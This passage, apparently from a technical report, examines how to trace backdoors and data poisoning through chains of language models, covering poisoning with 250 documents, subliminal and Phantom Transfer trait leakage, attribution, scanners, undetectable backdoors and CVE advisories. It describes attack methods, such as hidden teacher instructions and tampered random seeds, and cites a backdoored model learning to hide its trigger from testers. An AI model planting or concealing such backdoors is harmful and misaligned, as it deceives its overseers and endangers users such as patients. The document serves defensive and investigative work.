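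A hash that differs from the poisoned file's is much weaker evidence than a match, because removing one duplicate row or converting the file to another format changes the hash but leaves every planted example in place.

Even a matching hash doesn't show whether any example in the file is harmful, or what the model learned from it. It also doesn't show what happened to the data before the file reached the trainer. For example, the signed records from the training platform that Vandendriessche and colleagues built cover only the training step. If the hospital had mixed its notes with examples from the web before uploading them, the signed record would show one file with one hash.

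### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker could poison a model with a fixed number of documents, however large the training corpus. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. At the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues poisoned, that would mean planting 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger ones more data. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens, so that a model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

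The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every model size with 250. These documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. The attack still worked when their share was less than a twentieth of that.

A subtler behaviour than writing gibberish, such as leaving out side effects, might take more poisoned examples. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

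This makes an entry such as "web crawl, March 2026" too coarse for tracing. Even if accurate, it would look the same for a model that trained on the planted pages and for one whose maker had filtered them out. Spot checks wouldn't help much either. If documents in the largest corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and a reviewer reading a million at random would have only a 62% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents.

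A more useful record would include a hash of every document. At 32 bytes each, 260 million hashes take up about 8 gigabytes, which is small next to the corpus itself. The maker can avoid publishing them all by building a Merkle tree, which means hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. If the maker signs that last hash, it can later prove that a particular document was in the corpus by revealing about 28 other hashes.

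### The LAION-5B recall

Hashes of individual records have already helped with one large data recall. The non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5.8 billion captioned images from the web. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset included child sexual abuse images. The study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The tracing problem was similar to that of a backdoor, although nobody had planted these images to create one, because a few bad records were in a huge dataset that many developers had already used.

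A hash of the dataset file would have been little help because, as LAION pointed out at the time, the file contains only links to images. A website's owner can change the picture behind a link without changing the file, so two developers with identical files could have trained on different pictures.

LAION also had hashes of the pictures, which it had computed in early 2023 after a study warned that attackers could poison such datasets by substituting images. LAION (2024) compared its hashes with more than 16 million from child-protection organisations, added others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only material that those organisations already knew about. Ordinary hashes also miss pictures that have been resized, so Thiel used perceptual hashes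 as well, which change only slightly when a picture is slightly altered.

Finding the models trained on the dataset was less systematic. Thiel named the Stable Diffusion series of image generators, which were trained on parts of it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* adds Midjourney, and PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Google had confirmed using LAION data for the first version of its Imagen model. A list compiled this way could easily omit models whose developers had never disclosed their training data.

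The Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. The outcome was uneven:

| Item | What happened |
|---|---|
| LAION-5B | LAION withdrew it in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024 |
| Copies and derived datasets | LAION took down those it knew of and asked users to delete or clean theirs |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face | Runway, the company that had published it, removed it in August 2024 |
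| Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Civitai, another model-sharing site | Still available after Runway's removal |
| Models derived from it | Hundreds still available on Civitai |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the report, and people downloaded it more than 6 million times in its last month there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models and didn't mention the training data. Other people then uploaded copies. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* offers one file with the same hash as the original and a lower-precision file that a search for that hash would miss.

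Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on. Yet the model's description, preserved in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, names the LAION subset used to fine-tune it from version 1.2. One copy of the archive lists version 1.4 as the base model, so an investigator relying on that entry would trace the model to the wrong parent.

To establish which of the 2,236 links a particular model was trained on, an investigator would need the list of links in its training subset and the date when the developer downloaded the pictures. LAION made part of this easier by letting anyone compare a derived dataset with the cleaned version and delete any links the cleaned version lacked. The difference includes tens of millions of harmless links, so it doesn't reveal which links were illegal.

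The Stanford report argued for withdrawing models because they had been trained on illegal images, though it didn't claim that the images had drastically changed what the models could produce. A backdoor is harder to deal with because a dataset entry shows only that a model was exposed to the planted examples, not whether it learned the backdoor.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who looked at one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would notice the gibberish. Text written by another model can pass on unwanted behaviour without containing anything a reader would object to. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. Their main experiment worked like this:

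1. Give a copy of a model some trait, such as a preference for owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. Discard any answer that isn't a plain list of numbers.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.

The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful traits also carried over. When training on insecure code had made the teacher behave badly in general, its student gave harmful or antisocial answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. This happened even though Cloud and colleagues had removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. Training students on filtered solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect.

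A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 1, and a higher a gives a model a stronger preference for owls. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 1.1. On a question unrelated to owls, each model outputs a + b, so the teacher gives 2.1 and the student 2.0. Training the student to match the teacher's answer raises both of its weights to 1.05, and the higher a slightly increases its preference for owls.

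Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the teacher and student start from the same point and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step of training the student to imitate the teacher can't move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever data the training uses.

The example also suggests why the teacher and student need the same base model, or two that behave almost identically. In an unrelated model, liking owls might depend on a different weight, and raising a would do something else. In the experiments, GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B showed little sign of passing preferences to each other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass them to each other, probably because they share a starting point.

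### A backdoor sent through number lists

A preference for owls shows up whenever someone asks about animals, but a backdoor also needs a trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student model could learn both the behaviour and its trigger. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, which it did 95.5% of the time. The student came from the same base model and trained only on number sequences, with no names or French.

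The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names. It also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names the teacher had never seen in training, so it had learned something more general than a list of names.

Dubiński and colleagues made the transfer easier by keeping the half of the number lists most characteristic of the teacher and by training the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry much more information than the text alone. When they used only the text, they needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the last measurement. A record of distillation should therefore include whether the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities or only on its text.

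If subliminal learning were the only risk, a lineage graph could narrow the search. In the imaginary family, S started from another company's base model, so B's text would be unlikely to pass on a backdoor through subliminal learning. If S's maker had started from A or N, S and B would share an ancestor and the risk would be much higher.

### Phantom Transfer

That rule isn't safe, because a related attack works between unrelated models. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the teacher model answers ordinary requests while following a hidden instruction to be concise and to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. Two filters then remove anything that refers to the target. The remaining data looks harmless. For instance, one of the pro-UK examples converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

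GPT-4.1 still picked up the preferences from text written by Gemma-3, a Google model. Draganov and colleagues applied various defences to the data, then asked GPT-4.1 50 versions of "name your favourite" for each target. As a control, they deleted a random 10% of the examples.

| Target | Random deletion | Judge model that knew about the attack | Another model reworded every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
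| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

The judge model removed less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked. None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data stopped the attack for every target. Rewording cut the rate for Stalin from 33% to 8%, which is more than the marginal reduction they attribute to the strongest defences. A classifier trained on known poisoned examples cut GPT-4.1 mini's rate for Stalin to 0%, but left the other three at 34% to 56%.

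Draganov and colleagues also say the attack works regardless of which model writes the data and which trains on it. This is broadly right, but GPT-4.1 couldn't produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, and a pro-Reagan dataset that gave a rate of 96% in Qwen3-14B gave only 6% in Gemma-4-12B.

They also made a backdoored version, in which mentioning Reagan made models more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion. Direct questioning flagged every model with the ordinary pro-Reagan preference, but it also flagged 30% of clean models. It worked much less well on the backdoored models.

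Unlike Souly and colleagues' attack, this one depends on the poisoned share of the dataset. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as a mix of 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. The main experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned. A few hundred poisoned examples hidden in a large dataset would probably do little, but someone who fine-tunes a model entirely on text from one teacher is much more exposed.

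### Recording the teacher

Neither a person nor a well-informed judge model can reliably find this kind of poison by reading the text, so an investigator needs to know where the text came from. The provenance record has to link the teacher model to the dataset and the dataset to the student model. SPDX can already express both links. The dataset's maker has to record the link to the teacher when generating the text, because it can't be reliably recovered from the text later.

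A provenance record should describe how the teacher model was used as well as name it. The Gemma-3 model that wrote the pro-UK dataset was clean, and the preference came from an instruction at the start of each request. An investigator who traced the dataset to Gemma-3's hash and tested that file would find nothing wrong. The record should include the full instructions or their hash, any changes to the model while it was running, any filtering or rewording of the text, and the share of the final dataset that each teacher wrote. A dishonest supplier could still leave all this out and sell the text as human writing.

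### Working backwards with influence functions

The methods so far start with a suspect dataset and look for the affected models. If C starts leaving out side effects and nobody knows why, the hospital has to work in the other direction, from the behaviour to the training records responsible. Data attribution methods try to do this.

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate what would have happened if one record had been missing from training. Let n be the number of training records and g_record the gradient of the loss on the record in question. H is a matrix describing how steeply the training loss curves in each direction around the final weights. Removing the record would shift the weights by about H⁻¹g_record ÷ n. As before, the backdoor loss is low when the model is likely to misbehave, and g_backdoor is its gradient. The effect of the removal is then

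change in backdoor loss ≈ (g_backdoor · H⁻¹g_record) ÷ n

Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training records. The gradient of the backdoor loss is (2, 1), and one record's gradient is (1, 1). The training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second, so H⁻¹ turns (1, 1) into (0.25, 1). The dot product of (2, 1) and (0.25, 1) is 1.5, so removing the record would raise the backdoor loss by about 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015. An investigator calculates this for every record and examines those with the highest scores.

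For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 quintillion entries, so practical versions have to approximate it. Calculating a gradient for every record also takes about as much computation as one full pass through the training data. A faster search, such as one for documents that mention the drug, can narrow the candidates first, but only if the investigator already suspects the trigger.

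Another method avoids H by using copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. It computes the dot product of the two gradients at each copy and adds up the results. The most direct method trains many models on random subsets of the data and compares those that misbehave with those that don't, but training that many large language models is infeasible.

All these methods have trouble with redundant poison. If an attacker planted 500 documents and about 250 are enough, removing any one document would change almost nothing, so the correct estimate for each planted document would be close to zero. An approximate score may still rank the planted documents above the others, but it wouldn't measure how much of the behaviour they caused.

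### Single records and groups

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested how well a score for a training example predicts that example's effect on a model. They scored each number sequence by how much more likely a model was to write it when told to have a trait than when given a neutral instruction, then measured how far training on that sequence moved the model towards the trait.

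For single sequences, the correlation between the score and the effect of one training step was 0.05 to 0.27. Sorting the sequences into ten groups by score and training a separate student on each group for 200 steps gave a correlation of 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging usually strengthens a correlation, and ten groups is a small number, but the gap is large. The signal seems to be spread thinly over thousands of sequences, so an investigator might be able to identify the dataset responsible, but probably not the individual records.

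Gradients predicted the immediate effect of a training step well. But the relationship between an example's score and its effect changed during training, so scores from the finished model alone could be misleading. The scoring also requires knowing the trait in advance.

Correctly tracing a behaviour to its training data might not explain much. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that someone who traced a behaviour to a set of number lists still wouldn't see how the two were connected. They did find that gradients can carry a detectable trace of the teacher's trait before any student trains on the data. They found this when they had created the trait by directly adjusting the teacher's internal activations, and they tested only two fairly small models.

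### Poisoning forensics

Poisoning forensics looks for a group of records from the start. It begins with a known case of bad behaviour and narrows down the training data:

1. Sort the records into groups that affect the model in similar ways, for example by comparing their gradients.
2. Remove one group's influence, by retraining without it or by training the model to forget it.
3. If the bad behaviour weakens, keep that group as a suspect. Otherwise, clear it.
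4. Split the suspect group and repeat.

The grouping in the first step is essential. If the investigator split the data at random, each half would contain about 250 of the 500 planted documents, enough to create the backdoor by itself. Removing either half and retraining would leave the behaviour in place, so neither half would appear to be the source.

The accuracy therefore depends on how well the planted records stand out as a group. Documents with the same trigger probably do, while text from a Phantom Transfer teacher may be spread throughout the dataset. Each round also requires more training, which is practical for the hospital's fine-tune but would take a great deal of compute for A's pretraining. There, forgetting would have to replace retraining, and it might suppress the behaviour without showing which records caused it.

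Investigators can also look for a teacher model's hidden trait in the fine-tuned weights. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The hidden trait should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the skills needed for each task vary.

Suppose three datasets move a model by 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of some skill. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1, but dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the trait stands out. Egan and colleagues used this method to recover animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B without being told what the preferences were, and could then remove them with almost no loss of performance.

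The method always returns a direction, but that direction may be harmless, so the investigator has to amplify it and see how the model's behaviour changes. The method also works only if the investigator knows which datasets came from the same teacher model, which is another reason to record the teacher.

### From a descendant to an ancestor's data

None of these methods can easily trace from C back to the data that trained A. The hospital has C's weights and its own notes but not A's training data, so attribution could only rank the notes. Some notes would rank highest even if none were poisoned.

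Even if A's developer shared its data, the formula would be hard to apply to C. It assumes that the weights are near a minimum of the loss on that data, but C's weights have since moved to fit B's instruction examples and the hospital's notes. A small change in A's weights also grows or shrinks at each later training step. An exact calculation would have to follow that change through every step of both fine-tunes, which means repeating them.

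Starting with the lineage graph is more practical. The investigator tests B and A for the behaviour, finds the earliest model that shows it, and asks that model's developer to run the attribution on its own data. This could still point to the wrong stage, since some backdoors stay hidden until a later fine-tune activates them. If B shows the behaviour and A doesn't, the investigator should check B's instruction data first but shouldn't rule out A's data.

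S is the hardest to trace this way, because A's planted documents were never in its training data. Attribution could at best identify the text that B wrote. Without a record that B wrote that text, an investigator would have no reason to look at B's training data, let alone A's.

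## Using the records after a model is found to be poisoned

Suppose A's developer discovers the planted examples and confirms that they gave A the drug-name backdoor. The developer has to warn people. Someone then has to find A's descendants, decide which to examine first, test them, and withdraw, repair or accept each one. How much anyone can do at each step depends on what the makers of the later models recorded.

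| Step | Full records | Typical public records | No records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | The developer can contact the makers of all six descendants | Reaches the makers who named A, and the public | Public notice only |
| Find | All six descendants | About two of the six, if makers declared half the links | Only models that someone suspects and tests for descent |
| Rank | By kind of step, number of descendants and use | By downloads and likely use | By likely use alone |
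| Test | Known trigger, with the parent for comparison | Known trigger, often without the parent | Known trigger, one isolated file at a time |
| Repair | Repeat the later training on a clean A | Possible where makers kept their data and settings | Usually a switch to another model |

### Writing the advisory

An advisory that gives only A's name will miss copies that other people have renamed or converted. Advisories should also give A's hash (`a93f...`), the hashes of known conversions, and the stage of training at which the poison entered, which determines where the search has to start.

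Deciding whether to publish the trigger is hard. The hospital can't test C without it, but anyone who reads it can attack every unrepaired descendant. Software suppliers often handle this with an embargo, telling the makers of affected products first. A's developer can do the same only if good lineage records show who built on A. Early publication is probably right for this backdoor anyway, because ordinary patient notes contain the trigger and the omissions could harm patients even without an attacker.

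### Whether CVE covers learned behaviour

Everyone who dealt with Log4j could search for the same identifier, CVE-2021-44228. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program assigns public identifiers like this to known flaws. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, as they stood in April 2025, A could get one too. The rules allow an identifier for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, and they list backdoors as an example. They also forbid basing the decision solely on whether the product is AI.

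But the backdoor rule uses the word "MAY", so the numbering authority, which is often the product's own supplier, decides whether to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher authority decides. The rules favour assigning a number when people other than the supplier need to act, as B's developer and the hospital would.

In practice, CVE numbers are assigned more narrowly than the rules allow. OpenAI (2025) assigns them to flaws in software it distributes, excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks, and does not mention planted backdoors. The CVE Program's AI working group took the view in a draft playbook that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025).

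NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in model weights. It argues that a CVE number is useful when it identifies one fixable weakness. Any model can be jailbroken or made to leak training data, so a number for such a flaw would only restate a known kind of attack. This is persuasive for jailbreaks. NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, which fits A well: a backdoor that someone deliberately planted in a specific weights file. NVIDIA adds that supply-chain checks often handle such cases better, but checking signatures would not have exposed the backdoor in A, because every signature would have been valid.

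Someone who finds a backdoor can usually report it to the vendor. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found eligibility rates above 80% for model-specific problems such as data poisoning. But a private report gives the owners of models derived from the poisoned one nothing to search for.

The rules also fit descendants poorly. Products that share vulnerable code must share one number, and products that don't should get separate ones. C contains no copied block of A, so under a strict reading each descendant could need its own number, which might mean more than 100,000 numbers for a family like Qwen. Treating inherited behaviour like shared code and giving the whole family A's number would be more sensible. This matters most for private models, because under the rules flaws in products that were never public should not be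 numbered. If the hospital kept C to itself, A's number would be the only one it could use to find the problem.

### What "affected" would mean for a descendant

Once A has a number, each descendant's maker could publish a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable declaration of whether a known flaw affects a product. The usual reasons for "not affected" concern code. In the examples in *VEX-Bench* (2026), a project doesn't include the faulty module, never calls it, leaves the feature switched off, or doesn't run in the environment the attack needs.

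None of these reasons fits C. Its maker could truthfully state that A's file is not in the product, and a reader would wrongly conclude that C is safe. The maker also can't show that C never "calls" the backdoor.

Newer proposals for AI don't solve this. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) adds graded answers such as "Affected: Mitigated" and "Affected: Requires Review", which would suit a weakened backdoor, but the choice between them still depends on whether vulnerable code runs. The framework in *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) changed the verdict in 31% of AI-specific cases by checking what an agent actually used, but the flaws the paper describes were in serving software, connectors and libraries.

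A workable definition for weights would keep descent and behaviour apart:

- **Not exposed:** complete records show no path from the poisoned version of A, through weights or through training text.
- **Under investigation:** a path exists, but nobody has tested the model.
- **Affected:** the model misbehaves on triggered inputs more often than a clean model does.
- **Not observed:** the model passed a stated number of trials, which puts an upper limit on the rate.

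The last status is the important addition because it lets the hospital report a measured result. If C summarised 299 different triggered notes correctly, the hospital could report that the trigger probably causes errors in fewer than 1% of notes, which is more accurate than "not affected". Each statement should apply to one file hash, with the chat template and settings that the tester used. D needs its own statement because quantization can change a model's behaviour.

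### Finding and ranking the descendants

With full records, the descent query returns B, C, D, M, N and S, but security tools would not run it automatically. Safronov and colleagues point out that SPDX can attach a CVE to a file or package, and CycloneDX to a component, but neither connects the CVE to the models that depend on that component. A scanner that found the CVE for A would have to follow the parent links itself.

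Ordinary software still has a milder form of this problem. At a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), a speaker from Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match a flaw in one project to the products built on it. She proposed putting package URLs in SBOMs and searching for those.

The investigator should test C first, since it summarises real patient notes, and then B, because C, D, M and S all depend at least partly on how much of the backdoor B kept. S shouldn't be given low priority just because its weights came from another company. If B's text included summaries of notes about the drug, S may have learned to copy the omissions. A good record of the dataset would show whether those summaries were included.

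Lineage records don't show where a model is running. The hospital needs its own list of which departments use C and for what. Without one, it could identify C as affected within an hour but take weeks to find every copy.

### Comparing a model with its parent

A record also helps when nobody knows the backdoor's trigger. If it names the parent model, an investigator can subtract the parent's weights from the poisoned model's and study only what the later training changed.

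*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that finds the few directions in which fine-tuning changed a model most, then flags inputs that push the model's activations (the numbers passing through its layers) unusually far along them. Suppose the largest change raised the weight on one internal signal by 0.3. If that signal is normally about 0.1, the change adds 0.03. If an input raises the signal to 5, the change adds 1.5, and the monitor flags the input. On models with backdoors that bypassed safety training, the method stopped up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of inputs.

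In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a parent model and its fine-tune on the same unrelated text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. Adding that difference back to the fine-tuned model made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. The trace largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. This is a serious limit for tracing poisoned data, because an attacker who hides a few bad examples among many good ones is already doing the same thing.

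Both methods need a parent without the backdoor. C − B contains what the hospital's training changed, and C − A adds what B's developer changed. A's backdoor predates both steps, so most of it cancels out of both differences. Comparison would work well if the poison had entered with B's instruction data. For A itself, only A's developer could make a useful comparison, using copies of the weights saved during pretraining. Even an early copy might not be clean if the planted documents were scattered through the whole corpus.

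### Backdoor scanners and quantized models

Some scanners work without a parent model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that relies on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise their poisoned examples. It prompts a model to leak training text, then looks for fragments that produce unusual attention patterns and outputs. The scanner requires the model's weights, but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It should work best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. An answer that omits a side effect has no fixed wording, so a clean scan of C would be weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

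Quantization can make scanning harder. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted a simple backdoor in two image classifiers, using a small white square as the trigger. They then ran five well-known defences on each model at three levels of precision:

| Precision | Tests that detected the backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2 of 10 | 99.4–99.8% |
| 8-bit | 0 of 10 | 99.4–99.8% |
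| 4-bit (simulated) | 1 of 10 | 91.0–99.3% |

All three detections came from one defence, Neural Cleanse. For each label a classifier can give, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to every image. A label that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. In one full-precision model, the attacker's label needed a change of size 215.6, against a median of 282.1. In the 8-bit version, every label needed a change of exactly 27.9, so none stood out.

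Four of the five defences Pandey and Ye tested had already failed at full precision, so their results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that 8-bit quantization neutralises all five. Ten identical results also suggest that the gradient-based search had stopped working on the quantized model, not that the backdoor had become better hidden. The experiments used one simple attack on small image models, so they show only that language models might have the same problem.

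The warning still matters for D, which many people might download without seeing C. If D's record links to C, an investigator can scan C at full precision, as Pandey and Ye recommend. That scan would miss backdoors that appear only after rounding, so D also needs behavioural tests.

### Backdoors that efficient testing cannot find

Better scanners may still miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some cannot be detected by any efficient test.

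Their first result concerns testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature to the model, then uses a secret key to encode that signature in small details of an input. Without the key, finding an input that passes the check is as hard as forging a signature, so even someone who could query both the original and backdoored models couldn't feasibly find an input on which they differ. This assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. A tester who could examine the model's internals might still notice the check.

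The second result holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data. However, it covers a much simpler kind of model, which feeds randomly chosen features into a linear classifier, so it does not prove anything about ordinary language models. It also relies on a more specialised assumption, that a mathematical problem related to lattices is hard to solve.

In both cases the attacker trains the model or alters it afterwards. Someone who only posts documents on the web has far less control, so the theorems don't show that A's backdoor was undetectable. They also stop mattering once investigators know the trigger.

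These results mainly imply that passing tests can't establish that an untrusted supplier's model is clean. Buyers need evidence of how the supplier made it, which is an argument for attestations and re-derivation. But the second attack follows the normal training procedure on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a record could be correct about the data, program and settings, and an exact replay with the supplier's random seed would still reproduce the backdoor. To block this, the supplier and the verifier should generate the seed together, so that neither can choose it.

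### Withdrawing, repairing or accepting each model

Suppose the investigators test each descendant of A on 299 triggered notes and get these results:

| Model | Notes with side effects missing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| N | 240 | Withdraw, then repeat the fine-tuning on a clean A |
| B | 212 | Withdraw, then repeat the instruction tuning on a clean A |
| M | 58 | Withdraw, then merge the new C and the new N |
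| D | 31 | Withdraw, then quantize the new C |
| C | 9 | Restrict its use, then repeat the fine-tuning on the new B |
| S | 0 | Accept, but keep it listed as exposed |

As a stopgap, the hospital could replace the brand name with the drug's generic name before passing a note to C. It would have to test this substitution too, since a backdoor can respond to words related to its trigger. If the substitution isn't reliable, clinicians should write those summaries themselves.

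Withdrawing a model can damage the records. If B's developer deletes B's page, C's record will point to a page that no longer exists, and later investigators may not be able to connect C to A. The developer should remove the weights but keep the hash, the parent link and the advisory.

The possible repairs differ in cost and in how well anyone can show that they worked:

| Repair | Cost | Evidence that the backdoor is gone |
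|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a clean ancestor | Low if one exists, very high if A needs new pretraining | Strong, if the developer removed the planted examples |
| Remove the behaviour from C | Low | Only as good as the tests |
| Replace C with an unrelated model | New fine-tuning, integration and testing | Strong for this backdoor, but the new model has its own history |

The amount of computation needed for retraining depends on where the poison entered. For models of the same size, it is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If A trained on 10 trillion tokens and the hospital's fine-tuning used 60 million, pretraining A again would take about 167,000 times as much computation as repeating the hospital's step. If the poison had been in B's instruction data instead, A would already be a clean ancestor, and nobody would need to repeat its pretraining.

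The hospital can easily repeat its own training step only if it still has the notes, the settings and the training code. A provenance record identifies the exact versions used, but the hospital can't recover deleted files from their hashes.

Targeted removal needs neither a clean ancestor nor the old data, but subtracting a backdoor vector often leaves much of the behaviour in place. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues found that training a model against inputs that provoked its bad behaviour could make the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers. If the hospital tried to repair C directly, it would need to test variations of the drug name and repeat the tests after any later training.

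Replacement is the best choice when A's developer has disappeared or the records are too poor to repeat the chain. It usually costs more in engineering than in computing, because the hospital has to validate a new model with its clinicians.

### The House report on Chinese models

A report published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party gives some idea of how long replacement takes. In the foreword, they warn that companies can download, adapt and rename a Chinese model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

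Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the report warns that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The report's foreword uses those figures to describe a general pattern, citing the telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, whose hardware Congress set aside $5 billion to replace. For AI models, the foreword estimates that replacing derivatives would take months.

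The food delivery company DoorDash gave the committees a more specific estimate. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It expected replacing one model embedded in a larger system to take up to six months, but said it could switch away from the models in most other uses almost immediately. This is one company's own estimate, and DoorDash knew which models it was running.

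Cursor's customers were in a weaker position, because they could not learn that Composer 2 came from a Moonshot AI model until an independent developer identified it. This case is good evidence for the AI bill of materials and provenance standard that the chairmen recommend.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) offers weaker support for treating Chinese models as compromised. The security evidence it describes includes research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. That resembles a backdoor trigger, but it could also be a side effect of training a model to avoid those topics, and it doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. The report's other concerns, including dependence on Chinese suppliers and the hacking ability of freely available models, may justify some of its proposals, but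 they aren't evidence of a backdoor either.

Country of origin is also a poor search term in an incident. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that country-of-origin labels can hide the models a product was built on. A list of exact ancestor models would work wherever the poisoned base came from, while a list of Chinese models would not help if the base were American.

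### Objections to relying on records

Some security researchers worry that a long, tidy record will make people feel safer than they should. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed an AI SBOM at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and tried it on the laboratory's own language-model platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, they report that many entries rested on publishers' statements that nobody could check, and that a complete record didn't mean anyone understood the security risks. They also concluded that a list of components can't show how those components combine to create a vulnerability.

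Their answer was to attach evidence to the record, such as file checks and the results of backdoor probes, which they treat as signals for further investigation and not as certificates. This addresses the risk that people will take a record as proof of safety. In an incident, the greater danger is that the hospital searches its records for A, finds nothing because B's developer left A out, and stops looking. An incomplete record could then be worse for the hospital than no record. Records should therefore mark unknown parents as unknown, and owners of high-stakes models should run a weight test against A even when the search finds nothing.

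Suppliers also object that records expose trade secrets, such as which base model they chose or where they bought their data. Hashes protect private datasets fairly well, but they don't hide a public base model, because anyone can hash the public models and look for a match. A supplier could instead keep the record private and agree to disclose, during an incident, only whether its product descends from `a93f...`. An auditor with access to the record could check the answer. This protects most of the secret, but customers have to wait for a reply when they most need one.

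The last objection is that a dishonest supplier will lie, and no file format will prevent this. But most people who build on a poisoned base model are its victims and have no reason to hide where it came from, so investigators could still use their records to find much of the model family. Signing a false record is also risky for the supplier, since a test of the model's weights can later contradict it. That risk is smaller if the supplier offers the model only as an online service, because investigators can then only compare its answers with those of other models.
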